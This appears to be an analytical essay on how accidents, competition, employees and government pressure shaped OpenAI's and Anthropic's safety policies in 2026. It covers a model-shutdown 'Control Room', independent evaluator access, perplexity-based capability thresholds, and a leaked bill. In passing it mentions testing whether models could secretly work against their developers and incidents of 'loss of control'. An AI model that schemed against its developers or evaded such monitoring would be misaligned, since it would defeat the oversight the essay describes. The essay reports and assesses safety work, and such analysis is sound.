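OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November, with sections on research, internal use, public release and incident disclosure. According to IT之家, OpenAI now trains frontier models on systems kept off the live internet. It has also built a "Control Room" that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The Control Room is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own cutoff.

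OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new Preparedness Framework by the start of December, more than three months after it announced the rewrite. It said in August that it intended to involve external organisations, but it named none and didn't promise to consult the public. Constantin adds that in July OpenAI dissolved the preparedness team, which was responsible for the framework.

The delay has some advantages, since a framework written in two weeks would probably have covered little beyond the last accident, and a slower rewrite leaves time to consult people. Meanwhile, outsiders have to piece together OpenAI's rules from blog posts, some describing firm requirements and others only hopes. Critics would also find it harder to use California's SB 53 against OpenAI if they had to rely on a guideline that the company calls early and expects to change.

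### A promise about evaluators

Anthropic pledged in September to let independent evaluators work inside the company with an employee's access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on 12 September. Two months later OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what the firms may see, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. One of the firms, Apollo, will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months.

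This is much more than outsiders could see before, but it isn't what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

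That last rule could do harm, because an employee who thinks a test was rigged may not want the company to know that she has raised it. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

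The sources disagree about why OpenAI did it. ITPro writes that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, and cites the company's remark that the programme supports its commitments under the September accord with the White House. Mowshowitz thinks nobody was forcing the company. The remark isn't an admission that OpenAI was forced, especially as the accord is voluntary. Anthropic's pledge seems the most direct cause, since Altman was responding to it. But OpenAI was also under legal pressure by November. California had sued the company, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control".

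### Limits on superintelligence

OpenAI's statement of 30 November is mostly a proposal for what all developers should do. It grew out of an essay that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published eight days earlier. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed level of ability. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first level would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does.

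OpenAI suggests defining the levels using perplexity together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a better model has a lower perplexity. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the words that actually come next, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). For example, if Kestrel gives the next two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, as if Kestrel had been choosing between four equally likely words each time.

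The measure takes few resources to calculate and is harder to argue about than "meaningful help". But according to InfoCom, Pachocki himself acknowledged that laboratories can't easily compare their figures and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as reasoning in steps. Two versions of Kestrel could therefore have the same perplexity even if one could plan an attack far better because it reasoned for longer. OpenAI published figures for its own models, but they come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

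Altman and Brockman also want society to decide how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, a notable concession from people who run a frontier developer. Their statement leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

OpenAI's reason for wanting shared standards is close to the one Anthropic gave for version 3.0. OpenAI says that its halt in September put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It paused before asking its rivals to adopt shared standards, whereas Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause before it had to keep it.

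### Pressure from employees

In July 2026, AI industry employees pressed their companies in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Over the following months, company leaders began to use very similar language. The title of OpenAI's August announcement referred to "pacing model development", and Altman told reporters that it "is a good time to slow down". Amodei called his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI then listed "pacing the frontier" among its aims for governments in a policy paper on cybersecurity, and promised detailed proposals.

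The shared wording suggests that managers had noticed the letter, or at least the debate around it, but it is weak evidence that the letter changed any rule. The Hugging Face incident happened in the same month, and OpenAI cited that incident and Astra, not its staff, when it explained its pauses. The letter may have mattered more indirectly, because a chief executive who wants to slow down can do so more easily if the employees who would have to slow their work have already asked for it.

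### A government that wanted fewer limits

In early 2026 the US Defense Department asked Anthropic to allow any lawful use of Claude, which would have ended the company's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which can shut a firm out of defence work.

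Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law. Anthropic lost government business because of the department's pressure but did not give up the two limits at the time. By September, it was signing the White House accord alongside its rivals.

The dispute came to a head three days after Anthropic released version 3.0, but the timing is weak evidence of a connection. The two limits were rules about how customers may use Claude, while version 3.0 covered Anthropic's own decisions about training and release. A company trying to please the department would also have had little reason to loosen its own safeguards while holding out on the two points the department cared about.

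The case is awkward for anyone who wants public bodies to have more say over AI, because the department could argue that an elected government, not a company, should decide which lawful uses are acceptable. That is close to the argument that company officers shouldn't decide how much risk the public bears. One reply is that the people whom mass surveillance would affect should also have a say, and a defence department negotiating a contract isn't well placed to speak for them. A legislature that debated the question openly would have a much better claim to do so.

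### A leaked bill

Williams and Freund had also argued that Anthropic should be consistent: if it believed that only common rules could solve its problem, it should campaign harder for them. By October 2026 Anthropic had drafted a federal bill, which leaked. Critics on both sides attacked the bill, and Anthropic agreed to revise it. At the end of November, Amodei presented legislative proposals on the pace of frontier development, a few hours before OpenAI published its proposal on superintelligence.

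Here the objections plausibly did cause Anthropic to reconsider, since it agreed to revise the text after they appeared. The leak gave outsiders a chance to read a draft and object before it was final, which Anthropic's own procedure doesn't provide. But a bill is a request to legislators, and Anthropic could rewrite all of it without changing how it tests or releases its models. Agreeing to revise it was therefore a much smaller concession than restoring the promise to pause would have been.

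### Which pressures worked

The table compares what each source of pressure was pushing for with what happened.

| Pressure | Direction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Competition and politics, on Anthropic | Looser | It dropped the promise to pause |
| Critics of version 3.0 | Stricter | The Trust can request reviews, but the promise did not return |
| The Hugging Face incident and Astra | Stricter | OpenAI quickly changed its practices; the new framework is still to come |
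| Anthropic's pledge on evaluators | More open | OpenAI followed in two months, with narrower access |
| The employees' letter | Slower | Similar language from managers, but no rule that can be traced to it |
| The Defense Department | Looser | Anthropic refused |
| Critics of the leaked bill | Both | Anthropic agreed to revise it |

Accidents produced the fastest changes. OpenAI restricted its research systems immediately after the Hugging Face incident, whereas the critics of version 3.0 waited about two months for a modest amendment. An accident gives managers evidence they can't easily dispute and makes their existing practice look indefensible, which even a good argument about a future danger can't do. Relying on accidents is a bad way to learn about the largest risks, though, because the first serious accident may be the one the policy exists to prevent.

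Competition weakened one safeguard and spread another, and the burden each places on a company seems to explain much of the difference. An open-ended pause is a heavy burden for a company whose rivals keep going, so Anthropic stopped promising one. Inviting evaluators is a relatively light burden and easy for outsiders to see, so when Anthropic did it, OpenAI had a reason to follow. Even then, OpenAI offered less of the access that would have been most uncomfortable, such as private conversations with its staff. Outsiders who want a burdensome safeguard probably can't rely on one company's example to spread it, and may do better to seek a rule that binds all developers at once.
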